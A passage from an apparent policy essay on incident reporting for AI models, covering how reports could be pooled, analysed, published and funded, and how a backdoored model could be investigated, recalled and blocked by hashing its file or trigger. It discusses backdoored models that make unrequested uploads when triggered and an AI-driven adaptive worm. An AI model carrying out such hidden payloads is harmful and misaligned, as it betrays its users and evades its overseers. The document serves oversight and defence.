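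Duplicate reports of the same session have the same log hash, so the database can link them without anyone reading the log. Separate incidents with identical payloads have different hashes because their times and session numbers differ. Reports without a log would need a rougher match on model, time and app, and a person should check these before merging them.

### Who would analyse the reports?

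The developer shouldn't be the only one to assess the reports. It has the best data, but it also has a reason to classify a suspicious upload as a "network error", and it can't see reports on other companies' models. An independent centre could pool the reports, run the screening calculations every month, and read each report of an event on the danger list. If the centre received 100,000 reports a month and one in 1,000 described such an event, it would have 100 logs to read. If each log took a day, this would be full-time work for about five people.

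No single body collects all of today's reports. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report under a different article of the EU's AI Act to the country where the incident occurred, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports with those sent to the AI Office. If a general-purpose model with a backdoor is built into recruitment software, the evidence could be split between several countries and the AI Office.

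The centre would also need powers to investigate. For a hosted model, it should be able to make the provider replay a recorded session on the exact version concerned while the centre's staff watch. If the replay confirms the behaviour, the centre should be able to inspect the weights, training data and records of who supplied that data. The AI Office can already request access to models. In California, it is unclear what would happen after a company files a report, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

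A confirmed backdoor calls for a recall. The developer might first switch off the tools the payload needs, such as network access, and then move users to a version without the backdoor. The lineage records would show which other companies to warn. A regulator should be able to order these steps if the developer refuses, but it would first need to check that the replacement doesn't descend from the same base model.

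### Models with no supplier watching

The developer of an open-weight model may never learn how it behaves on other people's computers. New York's governor accepted this when she signed the RAISE Act. If someone else has modified a model, the report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

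Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and run a model. They also object to legal thresholds based on computing power, because an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. As an example of the danger from smaller models, they cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

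Nobody can count every use of an open-weight model, but a panel of companies could count their own. Suppose 20 companies that run the model together handle 5 million sessions a month and find five unrequested uploads. That gives a rate of one per million sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.3. The companies that join would probably be more careful than average, so the rate elsewhere could differ.

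A recall is harder too. Model-sharing sites could remove the file and warn everyone who had downloaded it while logged in. The centre could publish the file's hash, and software that runs models could refuse to load any file with that hash, as antivirus programs block known viruses. This would protect most honest users. But anyone can get a new hash by changing one number in the file, and compressed copies already have different hashes, so the centre would have to publish the hash of every known file derived from the original.

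### What to publish, and when

California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's emergency office will publish a yearly summary without company names, with the first due on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028. An outside researcher can't calculate a reporting ratio from a summary that doesn't identify the models.

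The FDA has a better approach. It publishes the coded fields of each report but withholds the written narratives. A public AI database could likewise list the model, date, event code and language for each report, and let only the centre's staff and approved researchers read the logs. Companies will object that raw counts make popular models look dangerous. That objection is fair, and it is another reason to publish usage counts with the reports.

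The centre could immediately name the affected versions of a backdoored model, so that customers can switch, but hold back the trigger until developers have withdrawn their hosted copies. Companies that still run an open-weight copy need protection in the meantime. If the trigger is a long random string, the centre could give them its hash, and their software could block any request containing text with that hash. A hash wouldn't hide an ordinary phrase, because an outsider could find it by hashing likely phrases.

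### Four proposals

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Weakness for finding backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Leading developers | Serious incidents and near misses, including those in testing and internal use | No usage counts |
| Dai, Raji and colleagues | Individual users | Problems with one particular system | Misses harms that users can't see |
| Longpre and colleagues | Outside researchers and others who find flaws | Flaws, on a standard form | Someone has to find the flaw first |
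| California's expert report | Developers by law, users by choice | Harms after release | Depends on where the law sets the threshold |

GovAI's seven recommendations would have brought the Hugging Face breach into the system. They cover near misses and incidents during testing, and call for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Developers would also have to plan a fix for each failure, and other companies would learn from it. These measures would do more to help investigate a suspected problem than to detect one, because detection also requires many minor reports and a count of how much the model is used.

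The minor reports would come from Dai and colleagues' aggregated individual reporting, the approach behind the group tests described earlier. It suits a backdoor that responds to ordinary requests in French, if users notice the payload. The developer only has to provide the usage shares.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) draws on software security to propose a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every company that may have the same flaw. This approach is the most promising way to find a backdoor triggered by a secret string.

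*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from a group of academics, favours combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 includes both, but users can report only the same four extreme events as developers, and the emergency office doesn't have to read users' reports.

The proposals complement each other fairly well because each covers a kind of evidence the others lack. If a legislature could add only one reporting requirement, usage counts would be a good choice. They cost a hosted provider very little, reveal nothing about individual users if small counts are left out, and let analysts calculate rates from the number of reports.

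### Burden, liability and cost

Developers object that a wider reporting duty would create too much paperwork for them and the regulator. The objection is reasonable if every alarm counts as a near miss. In the earlier monitoring example, about 1,080 alarms a day remained after the second check, and only 81 of these were real. Reporting them all would mean almost 400,000 reports a year from one developer. The number would be manageable if developers submitted monthly totals, with full reports only on dangerous events and on faults that a replay has confirmed.

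Liability is the more serious objection. A candid report explains what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may respond by writing less, or by not looking for faults at all. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

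GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. In November 2026, the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But a careless company could escape responsibility simply by filing a form. A narrower rule could stop regulators from basing a fine on a prompt report, while still letting injured people sue and removing the protection from anyone who reports late or leaves out what they know.

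The centre also needs funding. A staff of 50 at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Spread over the uses of a single model with a billion uses a month, that would be less than a tenth of a cent per use, so a levy based on usage looks affordable. The law should set the levy, so that companies can't threaten to withdraw their money after an unwelcome finding. For a voluntary scheme, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

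A levy is hard to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and the companies that release those models for free may earn nothing from them. Public money would probably have to cover that share of the cost, as it does for much of drug safety.
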